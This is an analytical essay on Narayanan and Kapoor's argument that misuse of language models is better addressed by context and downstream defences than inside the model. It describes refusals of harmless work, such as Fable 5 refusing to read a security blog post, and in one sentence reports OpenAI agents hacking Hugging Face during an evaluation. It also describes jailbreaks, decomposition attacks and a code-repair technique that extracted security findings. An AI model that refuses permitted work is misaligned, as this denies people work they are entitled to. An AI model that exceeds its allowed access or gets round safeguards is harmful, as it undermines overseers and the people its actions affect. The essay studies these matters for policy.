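# "AI safety is not a model property": Narayanan and Kapoor on deployment context

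## The essay's claim and the phishing-email argument

*AI safety is not a model property* is an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published on 12 March 2024 in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. It discusses how to stop people from using language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that inspecting or retraining a model can seldom solve this problem, because the harm an output does depends on who uses it, for what purpose and against what defences. They write that a question about safety makes sense only when one specifies a particular setting.

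Narayanan and Kapoor were arguing against the assumption that safety is a property of the model, which they thought was so common that hardly anyone stated it. They named four practices that rest on it. AI companies were spending heavily on red teaming, or testing a system by trying to make it do harm, before each release. Researchers were trying to make alignment, the training that makes a model behave as its developers intend and refuse certain requests, less brittle. Some safety advocates wanted to restrict open models, whose weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) anyone can download, run and alter. Policymakers were looking for a threshold of training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, above which the risks would justify intervention. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that policymakers had no meaningful basis for a figure and had settled "rather arbitrarily"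 on 10²⁶ operations.

That last charge is about half fair. The figure of 10²⁶ operations entered American policy with *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which attached reporting duties to models above it; the European Union's AI Act uses the lower figure of 10²⁵. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), which supports regulation, had already offered a rationale. It proposed starting with models trained on more compute than any before, and cited an estimate that 10²⁶ operations would meet that description. The number therefore marked the upper limit of what existed in 2023, and nobody had measured how dangerous models were at that level. The paper also said that the definition should eventually include features other than compute.

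The order's compute threshold is now out of date. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Jared Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, some of which advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A newer American order, number 14409, uses capability instead of compute. Classified tests of cyber skills will determine which systems count as frontier models, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026) in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. This measure is less arbitrary, but it would not satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor because it still bases danger on what the AI can do and leaves out where and against whom people use it.

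### Models, systems and deployment contexts

Much of the dispute is about what counts as "the AI". A *model* is the trained network itself, defined by its weights. It answers a request using only what training stored in those weights and what the request contains. A *system* is a model together with the filters, tools, instructions and accounts through which a company offers it. ChatGPT is a system, and the same model can be part of many systems. The *deployment context* is outside the system and covers who uses an output, for what purpose, with what other materials and against what defences.

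Each level has its own kind of protection. Model-level safeguards are trained into the weights. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives two examples: teaching a model to refuse harmful requests, and suppressing a capability so that the model cannot comply at all. System-level safeguards are those a provider runs around the model, such as a classifier that checks each request or a team that monitors accounts. *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, a December 2023 post by Narayanan, Kapoor and the philosopher Seth Lazar, gives another example. Changing the sampling temperature, a setting that governs how random a model's output is, can defeat alignment, but most chatbots never offer their users that setting. Downstream defences operate at the point where an attack arrives, such as email scanners and the checks that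 DNA-synthesis firms make on their orders.

For this argument, what matters most about the three is how much each has to work with. In the case of a phishing email, a message that tricks its reader into giving up a password or opening a harmful file, the difference looks like this:

| Protection | Example | What it can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level safeguard | A trained habit of refusing | The request, plus anything the user chooses to add |
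| System-level safeguard | Account monitoring | Every request the account has made |
| Downstream defence | Email scanner | The finished email, with its link and attachment |

The essay's claim would be familiar to safety engineers in older fields. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, point out that their profession traditionally assesses a system in its context of use. For a self-driving car, that means the road layout, the speed limits and the weather. Work on the most advanced AI models has typically started with the model itself, for instance by examining whether it can evade human control or will explain how to make a bomb, whatever the application. Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar had already recommended the work of Roel Dobbe, whose first lesson from system safety is to treat safety as a property of the whole arrangement of people, institutions and technology.

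Mulligan, Marda and Wang (2026), in *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, find many of the 2024 essay's criticisms compelling and use Hurricane Katrina to illustrate the wider view. The broken levee led to a $14.5 billion flood control system, but weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths, and a better levee does not fix those problems. AI practice has been slow to adopt this wider view. According to *Safe for Whom?* (2025), most safety evaluations still test isolated prompts and replies, and their scores often fail to predict how a system performs in real use.

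### The argument from phishing

Narayanan and Kapoor do not deny that language models help phishers. In small tests of their own, they found that models could write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person from public information. Their doubt is about whether the model is a sensible place to stop this. Set out step by step, with the fourth step, which they leave unstated, filled in, the argument runs:

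1. The text of a phishing email is ordinary. It might tell someone that a project deadline is close and ask them to click on a link or open an attachment, as any number of honest emails do.
2. The malice lies in the web page behind the link, or in the attached file.
3. The model that writes the email never receives the page or the file. The attacker has no need to supply them and can add them afterwards.
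4. The model therefore has the same information when a phisher asks for the email as when an honest person does.
5. So it can refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails.

The reasoning from the third step to the fifth is valid. A model can decide whether to answer or refuse based only on what it receives, so if two people send it identical words, any difference in how it treats them must be due to chance. Suppose a thousand people send the same request and ten of them are phishers. Answering everyone lets through ten harmful requests (false negatives), while refusing everyone turns away 990 harmless ones (false positives). Training can make the model more likely to answer or to refuse, but it cannot make the model refuse only the ten phishers. A more capable model would do no better, because nothing in the text distinguishes the phishers from everyone else.

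The conclusion is worded a little too strongly. A model could refuse to write urgent, personalised emails that contain a link and still write all others. This would hurt marketers, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, but not people who want a thank-you note. The harm to honest users depends on how many of their requests resemble requests for phishing emails.

The argument depends more heavily on its third step. Someone who types the word "phishing" into the request gives the model the context that was supposed to be missing, and someone who pastes in the address of a fake login page gives it more. A careful attacker does neither. How many attackers are careful is an empirical question, and Narayanan and Kapoor offered no data on it in 2024.

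*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, expands the example from one email to a whole attack. The attacker scans social media profiles, picks out people who have posted personal details, writes each of them a message, and uses the credentials this harvests to exploit the compromised accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor write that none of these tasks is inherently malicious; the harm comes from how the attacker combines them, and that combination exists only in the attacker's code. This version is stronger in one respect, since a program can send each task to the model as a separate, innocent-looking job. But the last task is a poor example, because breaking into accounts with harvested credentials is plainly wrong unless the owner has hired someone to test the defences.

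Narayanan and Kapoor think that giving the model the missing context would make people less safe overall. They accept that a model with extensive access to a user's personal information could judge intent better. But this access would violate the security principle of least privilege, under which each part of a system gets only the access its task requires, and it would create a store of personal data for attackers to steal.

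### Bioweapons and misleading news

The essay makes the same argument about two more serious worries. One is that language models will tell terrorists how to make a pathogen. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this information is already on the internet, and that the hard parts are obtaining raw materials, culturing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the pathogen. A model could help somewhat with that work, as it can with nearly all knowledge work. But most of the questions would be about synthetic biology in general, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to avoid helping at all.

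Narayanan and Kapoor make two separate arguments in that passage. The first, that the information is already public, is about how much a model adds, and it could become false as models improve. Only the second, that a would-be terrorist's questions look like any biologist's, repeats the phishing argument. It also sets a very high standard, because being sure that a model never helps would require blocking the whole field, while blocking much less might still make the work slower or more error-prone. The parallel with phishing is also incomplete. Honest and dishonest requests for an email can match word for word, but Narayanan and Kapoor say only that most of the terrorist's questions are general, so some may not be.

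The other worry is disinformation. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a model trained to refuse every request to write something false, which they think unlikely, would not be enough to prevent it. They cite research which found that true but misleading material does far more damage on social media than outright falsehood, 50 times more in the case of vaccine hesitancy. A propagandist could therefore ask the model for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading frame separately. This case fits the pattern better than the bioweapons one does, because the frame, like the attachment to a phishing email, carries the harm and is never shown to the model.

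Homework is a lower-stakes example. A model asked to write about the causes of the First World War cannot tell whether the essay is for a school assignment.

The people whose policies Narayanan and Kapoor opposed already accepted that harm depends on context. *Frontier AI Regulation*, which supported rules for the largest models, had acknowledged eight months earlier that the harmfulness of an output "may depend almost entirely on context" that developers cannot see while building the model. Its example was copywriting, which helps a company with its internal communications and helps a propagandist spread lies. But the paper drew nearly the opposite conclusion from this. It argued that regulators should step in during development as well as after it, because a developer cannot foresee every user or every dangerous ability, and because a released model spreads quickly.

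### Unbreakable safeguards would not help

This argument differs from the more familiar one that safeguards in models do not hold. Users find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what it was trained to refuse. Narayanan and colleagues had made the familiar argument in December 2023. They focused mainly on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer. They argued that anyone with even a small budget could pay to have the resulting behaviour trained out of an open model, and that a government could train a model of its own.

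In March 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor made a different claim. They now wrote that jailbreaks are "potentially fixable" and turned to misuse that breaches no safeguard. Even if a model never did anything its developers had forbidden, the phisher would still get the email, because no developer forbids emails about deadlines. The argument therefore doesn't depend on whether models can be jailbroken. Narayanan and Kapoor have not always kept it separate from the point that safeguards can be broken. *AI as Normal Technology* starts from the finding that refusal training is "extremely brittle" and then calls this limitation inherent, but the reason it gives, missing context, would apply equally to training that was not brittle.

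### What the essay covers, and what its title adds

Narayanan and Kapoor say that the essay is "primarily about misuse", whether malicious or something like cheating on homework. They allow "a few exceptions" within misuse, namely sexual images of children and memorised copyrighted text, which are objectionable however they are used. They think the argument often applies to bias, toxicity, accidents and several other failures, "though less strongly", but they do not develop it for those cases. They set aside overreliance on flawed legal or medical advice from chatbots, and say that studying models makes sense for that problem.

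Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defences against misuse to move outside the model, but they don't call alignment or red teaming useless. Their earlier post with Lazar credited alignment with making chatbots fit to sell. Before alignment, a prompt as short as "Two Muslims walked into a" could make GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, produce offensive stereotypes.

The title "AI safety is not a model property" covers all of AI safety, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue for a narrower claim, that for most kinds of misuse, examining the model alone will not reveal whether harm will follow. The subtitle adds that trying to make a model that nobody can misuse is like trying to make a computer that nobody can use for bad things. Readers tended to remember this line, and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, where Narayanan was a faculty associate, quoted it in its notice of the essay. It is hard to dispute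 that no model can prevent all misuse, but a model may still prevent some, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves allowed in 2025 that alignment creates friction for casual wrongdoers. Cullen O'Keefe (2024) corrected the original title in the title of his reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He uses the same three levels of model, system and deployment context, and argues that the best place to intervene varies from case to case.

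A reader who teaches law put the same objection differently in the comments under the essay. People can use any technology for harm, the reader wrote, citing the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the opioid crisis, but modern societies still have elaborate rules to make planes and drugs safe in ordinary and even slightly careless use. The reader concluded that a technology's own properties matter and that the case, "or at least the title", was overstated, but agreed that context matters and that developers should bear responsibility for safe use. Rules on airworthiness guard mainly against accidents, where Narayanan and Kapoor had already said their argument was weaker, so the comment counts more against the title than against the reasoning about phishing.

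## Can harmful requests be told from harmless ones?

The phishing argument assumes that a model cannot tell a harmful request from an honest one. This must be true when the two requests are worded identically, but real requests often differ a little. How much a small difference helps depends on how rare harmful requests are, and on how bad it is to refuse an honest request or fulfill a harmful one.

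### Rare attacks and good filters

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI company receives 1,000,000 requests to write emails, 100 of them from phishers. If the phishers' requests read like everyone else's, refusing some share of all requests would, on average, block the same share of phishing and legitimate ones. Now suppose the wording differs enough for a filter to catch 90% of the phishing requests while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest.

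| Policy | Phishing requests stopped (of 100) | Honest requests blocked (of 999,900) |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse 10% at random | 10 | 99,990 |
| Refuse 90% at random | 90 | 899,910 |
| Filter that uses the wording | 90 | 9,999 |

The filter blocks 90% of phishing requests and 1% of honest ones, whereas refusing requests at random would mean turning away 90% of honest ones to stop as many attacks. The filter therefore separates the two better than Narayanan and Kapoor allow for when they write that a model can refuse phishing emails only by refusing emails. But it still blocks 111 honest requests for every phishing request it stops, so fewer than one in a hundred of the requests it blocks come from phishers. For phishers to make up even half of them, the filter could wrongly block only about one honest request in 11,000.

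Whether it is worth refusing 111 harmless requests to stop one harmful one depends on the harm. It probably isn't worth it to stop an email that a phisher could write unaided in ten minutes. Preventing serious help with a pathogen would easily justify that many refusals, which is why some developers block whole categories of request.

The calculation also assumes that a phisher gives up after one refusal. If each rewording had an independent 10% chance of getting through, seven attempts would give the phisher better than even odds of success.

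### Models that knew and complied

Fred Heiding and Simon Lermen (2025) describe two experiments in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims*. In the first, they sent six leading models 40 requests each, of four types, for scam messages aimed at older people, and used a seventh model to judge whether each reply amounted to phishing. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 complied least. The other four, from Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta, each complied with one or more types of request at least 70% of the time.

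In the second experiment, Heiding and Lermen sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve volunteers, or 11%, clicked on a link. The volunteers knew they had joined a study about emails, which may have made them more careful. The result shows that AI-written emails can work, but they sent no human-written emails for comparison, so it doesn't show whether AI-written emails work better than a scammer's own.

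How the first experiment bears on the essay's premise depends on whether the requests revealed their purpose. Two of the four types openly named phishing. A model that complied with those requests had the context that Narayanan and Kapoor say is missing and wrote the email anyway, which is a failure of training that better training can reduce. The other two types are closer to the essay's case, although they asked for the kinds of messages that scammers favour, which is a clue to their purpose. The experiment doesn't show how often real phishers reveal their purpose, because the researchers wrote the requests, with a model's help.

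Heiding and Lermen agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that one generally cannot tell a message's intention from its content, since malicious and legitimate messages can be identical in form. They are writing about the software that protects inboxes, so their point also counts against the email scanners that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, though a scanner does at least receive the link, the attachment and the sender's address.

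### The Fable 5 dispute

Computer security is a harder case than email because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. Both look for vulnerabilities, the flaws in software that let an intruder in. In June 2026, this overlap led the US government to restrict a commercial AI product.

On 9 June Anthropic released two products built on the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners, who used it for defensive security work under Project Glasswing. How dangerous the model was therefore depended on which safeguards it had and who was using it.

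Fable's safeguards were cautious from the start. SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, complaining that Fable rejected anything even tangentially related to security, including a request to read a blog post.

Three days after the release, the government applied export controls to both products. Researchers at Amazon had reported that they could get security findings from Fable 5 by asking for ordinary code repair, including, in one case, code showing how to exploit a flaw. The order barred all foreign nationals from using either product, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off access for everyone.

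The controls ended on 30 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and replies, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledges that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often than before during routine coding and debugging.

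Anthropic had an interest in calling the finding minor. The government's reasons are harder to assess, because Anthropic says the letter it received gave no details of the security concern. CyberScoop quoted Senator Mark Warner asking whether "objective national security concerns or something else" lay behind the order.

Anthropic calls its general approach a "safety margin". It sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, so only requests that look clearly safe get through. In the email example, this would mean blocking more than 1% of everyone else to catch more than 90 of the 100 phishers. The margin also makes some jailbreaks less harmful, because a user who gets only slightly past the classifier reaches material that was probably harmless. Anthropic counts the Amazon technique among these jailbreaks. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than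 for any earlier release.

The system sent blocked requests to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. This makes a false positive less harmful than in Narayanan and Kapoor's examples, where an honest user gets nothing, and it limits an attacker to what the weaker model can do.

Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security, had read the Amazon paper at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the requests had worked because they were defensive. In her view, Anthropic could not remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs and checking the fixes. She did not dispute that the technique was easy, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune, but argued that Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it.

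When Fable returned, Moussouris complained in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that defensive work now often fell back to the weaker model. She wrote that the organisations that most needed AI's help would suffer most, because most of them would never qualify for Mythos.

Moussouris was at least partly wrong that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed", since Anthropic did block nearly all of it. But the fix also blocked more honest work, and she was right about that drawback. Later in 2026 the company moved towards her position. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that the next version would be allowed to look for vulnerabilities, but not write exploits for them, and that users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interventions from the security safeguards. Part of that reduction came from permitting work that the company had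 previously blocked, so it is weak evidence that the classifiers had become better at recognising attackers.

### Sorting by danger instead of intent

Anthropic comes close to conceding the essay's premise in its written rules. It sorts security requests into four classes: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. High-risk dual use includes penetration testing, in which a client pays someone to try to break into its systems. The company writes that the legitimate case differs from the harmful one in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". Because the classifier cannot detect either, Anthropic planned to block this work in Fable 5 until it had better ways to give access only to people it trusts.

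The company originally blocked help with finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not find. This rule also sorts requests without guessing the user's intentions. It relies on how much the answer would add to an attacker's abilities, which is easier to estimate. This kind of safeguard is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument because it needs no context about the user. However, it denies honest experts the most valuable help.

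The same rules work less well for phishing. They prohibit phishing that delivers malware, but these particular classifiers don't cover scams without malware. Whether an email delivers malware depends on its link or attachment, which the user doesn't have to show the model.

Biology requests are also easier to sort by topic than by purpose. Fable 5 launched with almost all of them blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier cut the number of requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%, by letting through more everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework. Anthropic kept virology, toxicology and molecular design blocked, on the grounds that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research, and that some ordinary research is itself dangerous. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires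 growing the pathogen it protects against.

### Strong classifiers and missing information

Classifiers have nonetheless become much harder to defeat. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that human testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking one such system without finding a universal jailbreak. Here, a universal jailbreak meant a method that could consistently extract detailed answers to all of the test's questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

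In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested four commercial models with several hundred thousand prompts that recombined known attack techniques. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker would need to spend more than $14,000 to find one by this method. Finding one for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI cautions that it did not try every attack, so the results don't show that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are secure.

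These results weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's claim in *AI as Normal Technology* that the brittleness of refusal training is unlikely to be fixable. Prices differed more than a hundredfold between products on sale at the same time, which suggests that brittleness depends a good deal on the developer's effort. But part of Fable 5's protection comes from classifiers around the model, and the test measured the whole system, so it doesn't show that training alone can make a model this robust.

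FAR.AI's results also aren't very relevant to the problem of missing information. Its testers made harmful requests and tried to get them past the safeguards, whereas a phisher who asks for an email about a deadline doesn't need to evade them, because the request looks harmless. The equivalent in biology is a decomposition attack. Wybitul (2025) explains in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that an attacker breaks one plainly harmful question into mundane technical ones, which a provider can't refuse without turning away legitimate researchers. A classifier outside the model has the same problem if it reads only the conversation, because it has no more information about the user than the model does.

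Eric Rescorla, a security engineer, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, calls safeguards "modestly effective" for models that a company hosts, and notes that sophisticated users can turn to open models instead. Because attackers can avoid the safeguards this way, the argument would hold even if a classifier could identify every user's intent.

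### Checking who the user is

Wybitul proposes using verified credentials to supply context that a request lacks. Existing safeguards infer a user's situation from what the user types, so users can easily invent one. A university's confirmation that someone works in its virology department is harder to fake.

In the proposed system, the provider would define risk categories, such as advanced virology, and a classifier would check whether the model's answer falls into one of them. If it does, the system would block the answer unless the user has the credential required for that category. Everyday requests would need no credential, and the system would refuse clearly harmful requests no matter who made them. In borderline cases, it would allow the answer, with extra logging for later review.

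Wybitul offers this as a concept and has not tested it. He lists its drawbacks as loss of privacy, unequal access and friction from false positives. A credential also doesn't guarantee good use, since a real virologist may have bad intentions or lose control of an account. Requiring credentials lowers the share of attackers among the people who get through, but doesn't make the filter better at recognizing harmful requests. That may be enough when the honest users are few and belong to known institutions. It does little in the email example, because nearly everyone has a legitimate reason to want an email.

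Companies have started to build such tiers. Mythos 5 was one, and Anthropic later set up verification programmes for security and life-science professionals. OpenAI has a similar scheme for selected institutions, and its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* admits that standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some legitimate researchers. Moussouris's complaint about Mythos applies to all of these tiers. A small hospital's security team may need the help more than a large bank's but find it harder to qualify.

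A variation is to give users only specific outputs from the model, such as a patch or a security alert. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that this carries much less risk. Users still benefit from the model, but a malicious user has far less opportunity to steer it towards an attack.

All of these measures put the decision about trust outside the model, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. A provider that checks credentials, for example, can distinguish between two people who send identical words. Such measures count against reading the essay to mean that providers can do little about misuse and must leave it to email scanners and other downstream defences.

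### Watching the whole account

Narayanan and Kapoor favoured getting context by investigating misuse afterwards. In a footnote to *AI safety is not a model property*, they explain why this is easier than preventing misuse request by request. An investigator can look at hundreds of requests from one account. If an attack has already happened, such as a disinformation campaign that used a model's text, it is evidence of what the requests were for. A person can also take time over a judgement that an automated check must make immediately.

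The extra requests can make the illustrative filter much more useful. Suppose that it blocks nothing, and the company instead reviews any account with at least five flags in 20 requests. An account that sent only phishing requests would average 18 flags. If flags fell on honest accounts at random, only one or two honest accounts in a million would reach five. In practice, some honest users would trip the filter repeatedly, such as a marketer who writes urgent emails with links. A human reviewer would still have to separate the marketers from the phishers, but from a much shorter list. An account's history can also reveal a suspicious combination of requests, such as collecting details from strangers' social media profiles and then writing to each of them, even when each request looks innocent on its own.

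Monitoring usually catches an attacker only after some of the emails have gone out. An attacker can also spread the work over many accounts or several companies' models. Anthropic says that people who copy its models' abilities already use thousands of fake accounts. Monitoring also requires someone to keep records. Anthropic began holding Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, which it said harmed its relations with them. It later announced a system in which business customers store the data themselves and by default do any human review. That should work against a rogue employee or a stolen password, but less well if the customer is the attacker.

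There is little evidence on how well account monitoring works. Heiding and Lermen cite a report by OpenAI that it had disrupted more than forty malicious networks, but that count doesn't show how many it missed. Even if monitoring worked very well, it would support the essay's claim that safety is not a model property, since the safeguard would again be outside the model.

### Telling the model more about its user

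If a model could tell harmful requests from harmless ones when given more information about each user, that would count directly against the essay, because the decision would still rest with the model. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in 2025 that giving the model this information would violate the principle of least privilege and create a store of personal data for attackers to steal. Rescorla gives a practical example of the danger, in which a malicious email causes an AI assistant to leak the user's other emails when it summarises the message.

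Their reply is weaker where an assistant already has the data for another reason. Someone who asks an assistant to manage their inbox has already accepted most of the exposure, so a safety check that reads the same inbox adds little more. Wybitul also shows that least privilege doesn't rule out every use of context. He cites it in favour of credentials, which restrict what a user can get from the model without giving the model a personal history to read.

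A more basic difficulty is that the user decides what to connect. A phisher can open an account with an empty inbox, or fill one with invented correspondence from a marketing firm. The extra data, like the request itself, would then come from the person whose honesty is in doubt. Checking this data might catch careless attackers, but a company would have to collect private information from every honest user.

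## What the authors recommend, and the policy objections

If a model often can't tell what its user intends, others have to do much of the work of preventing misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor made four recommendations in *AI safety is not a model property* about where that work should happen and who should do it. They have since developed these into a broader position on AI policy, which conflicts with the view that governments should control the release of powerful models.

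### Defences where the attack lands

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that downstream defences should be the main protection against misuse. For phishing, this means email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. In 2025 they added browser protections, operating-system features that block unauthorised access, and security training for staff. None of these depends on which model wrote the email, so they still work when an attacker uses a model that refuses nothing.

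Narayanan and Kapoor write that scanners have become "pretty good" over two decades, but give no figures. If AI makes attacks cheaper, attackers can send more of them, and even a good scanner will let more through. A scanner that stops 99% of phishing emails lets through ten of every 1,000. If attackers send ten times as many, it lets through 100.

Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that these defences "impose a great cost on the rest of society". For example, AI can now fake any photo or video, so everyone has to learn that a realistic picture proves nothing. This is a good objection on grounds of fairness, because the developer keeps the profits while schools and hospitals buy the scanners. It doesn't show that safeguards in the model would work any better, but a fair comparison has to include what schools and hospitals spend.

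### Marginal risk

Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend judging a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other technology already pose. They had helped a large group of researchers develop a method for this in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An assessor picks a specific threat and asks how large the risk is without open models and which defences already address it. The assessor then looks for evidence that open models increase the risk, considers how hard it would be to defend against the increase, and states the assumptions behind the assessment.

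The group found that open models added little risk for automated vulnerability detection. Attackers already had tools such as fuzzers, programs that feed software odd inputs until it crashes, and defenders can use the same tools to find flaws first. But the group found a substantial marginal risk for non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual pictures of real people who have not agreed to them. An image model lets someone with no editing skill produce such a picture in minutes, and the victim has no defense comparable to patching software.

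Intimate imagery is an awkward case for the advice to put defences outside the model. Narayanan and Kapoor first listed it as an exception to their argument, then corrected themselves in a footnote after a reader pointed out that a model lacks the context to determine whether the person pictured consented. As with phishing emails, the only way to refuse the harmful requests is to refuse all of them. But they consider a blanket refusal worthwhile here, because refusing to make nudes does much less damage than refusing to write emails. So a defence inside the model can make sense even when the model lacks context, at least if the model is closed and users can't retrain it.

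Low marginal risk is also a weak justification for adding risk, because small increases compound. If ten releases in a row each increase the number of successful attacks by 5%, the total rises by 63%, even though every developer can truthfully say that its own model made little difference. Comparing the risk after each release with the risk at a fixed date, as well as comparing each model with its latest competitor, would reveal the increase.

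Findings of low marginal risk can also go out of date. In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that fuzzers and similar tools had been "superhuman" for years and that society had absorbed them. By September they were less confident, writing in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) that AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, might plausibly tip the balance towards attackers. They also admitted that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at cybersecurity. The 2024 result may have been right about the models of that year, but it is little help in deciding what to release now.

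### Red teaming as an early warning

Narayanan and Kapoor want red teams to find out how much attackers can do with the best available AI, so that defenders can prepare. They see less value in a company testing whether people can misuse its model, because they think the answer is always yes. Red teams could instead watch for whether AI can run an entire cyberattack, from choosing the target to hiding the traces. For disinformation, they might build a bot that can argue persuasively about politics over a long period.

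Building such tools is risky in itself. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on computer security, where the general view is that it's better for everyone to have attack tools than for only attackers to have them. This assumes that defenders can act on what the tools reveal. A software company can often patch a flaw within days, but nobody can protect a population from a new pathogen that fast, so the lesson applies poorly to biology.

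A warning also has to come early enough for defenders to act on it. Suppose testers find that a new model can break into hospital networks, and hospitals need four months to fix the weaknesses. The warning does little good unless the developer delays the model's release or limits access to it for about that long. Early warning therefore works best alongside some control over releases, and Narayanan and Kapoor generally distrust such control.

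Narayanan and Kapoor want third parties to lead this testing because developers have a reason to avoid it. If a red team gets a chatbot to give out dangerous information, the company can train the behaviour away and avoid bad press. If the team shows that the model is good at hacking, the company can't prevent that use and has to admit it is releasing the model anyway. They also criticise OpenAI's study of biological threats for not testing whether AI helps anyone get the lab, reagents and equipment that an attack also requires. They thought the study's comparison, between access to a language model and access to the internet alone, was much better than those in earlier studies.

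Events in 2026 don't quite fit this account of developers' incentives. In April, Thompson (2026) described a shift among the leading AI companies from speed to "paranoid caution", after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was too dangerous for general release. Anthropic was able to publicise the hacking ability it had found because it could limit access to selected partners, an option that Narayanan and Kapoor left out. Announcing that a model is alarmingly capable is also good advertising. The incentive not to look for dangerous abilities is probably stronger for a company that plans to publish its model's weights, since it can't restrict access later.

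Outside testers can have biases too. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that much of the evidence on biological risk had come from groups funded by a few organisations in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that takes AI catastrophe seriously. Public money might help, but members of a congressional committee had already complained that the federal standards agency wasn't transparent about how it planned to allocate such money.

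### Who should pay for misuse

Narayanan and Kapoor think people keep treating safety as a model property partly because it makes blame easy to assign. On that view, a company would be liable only if its model broke a safety guarantee. If harm depends on context, the attacker, the developer, the company hosting the model and the organisation with weak defences may all share responsibility.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite the least-cost avoider principle, which gives responsibility to whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. Because spotting misuse afterwards is easier than building safety into a model, they would require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. This rule is sensible for companies, but it does nothing about a phisher who runs an open model on a private computer.

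They also argue that developers should bear some of the costs of harmful uses, since they profit from the beneficial ones. This is a moral claim, and they add that "legally speaking, we have no tool to enforce that."

The claim that the law has "no tool" is too strong, because American product liability law already expects manufacturers to plan for some foreseeable misuse. But a phishing victim would struggle to win a case, because they would have to show which model wrote the email and that the attack would have failed without it. A court might also decide that the scammer's crime caused the loss. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) makes the more moderate claim that existing law is inadequate, and proposes three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

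Under full liability for misuse, a developer would have to compensate every phishing victim but would lose only a subscription fee when it turned away an honest marketer, so it would refuse to write far too many legitimate emails. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that liability suits AI better than assessing risks in advance, but that causes are hard to establish and the threat of lawsuits may discourage development.

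In September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan took a firmer line on AI agents, writing that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do and that policymakers should make this clear. They were responding to incidents such as one in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. Assigning liability in a case like that is much easier than for a phishing email, because no scammer shares the blame.

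### Resilience or control over releases

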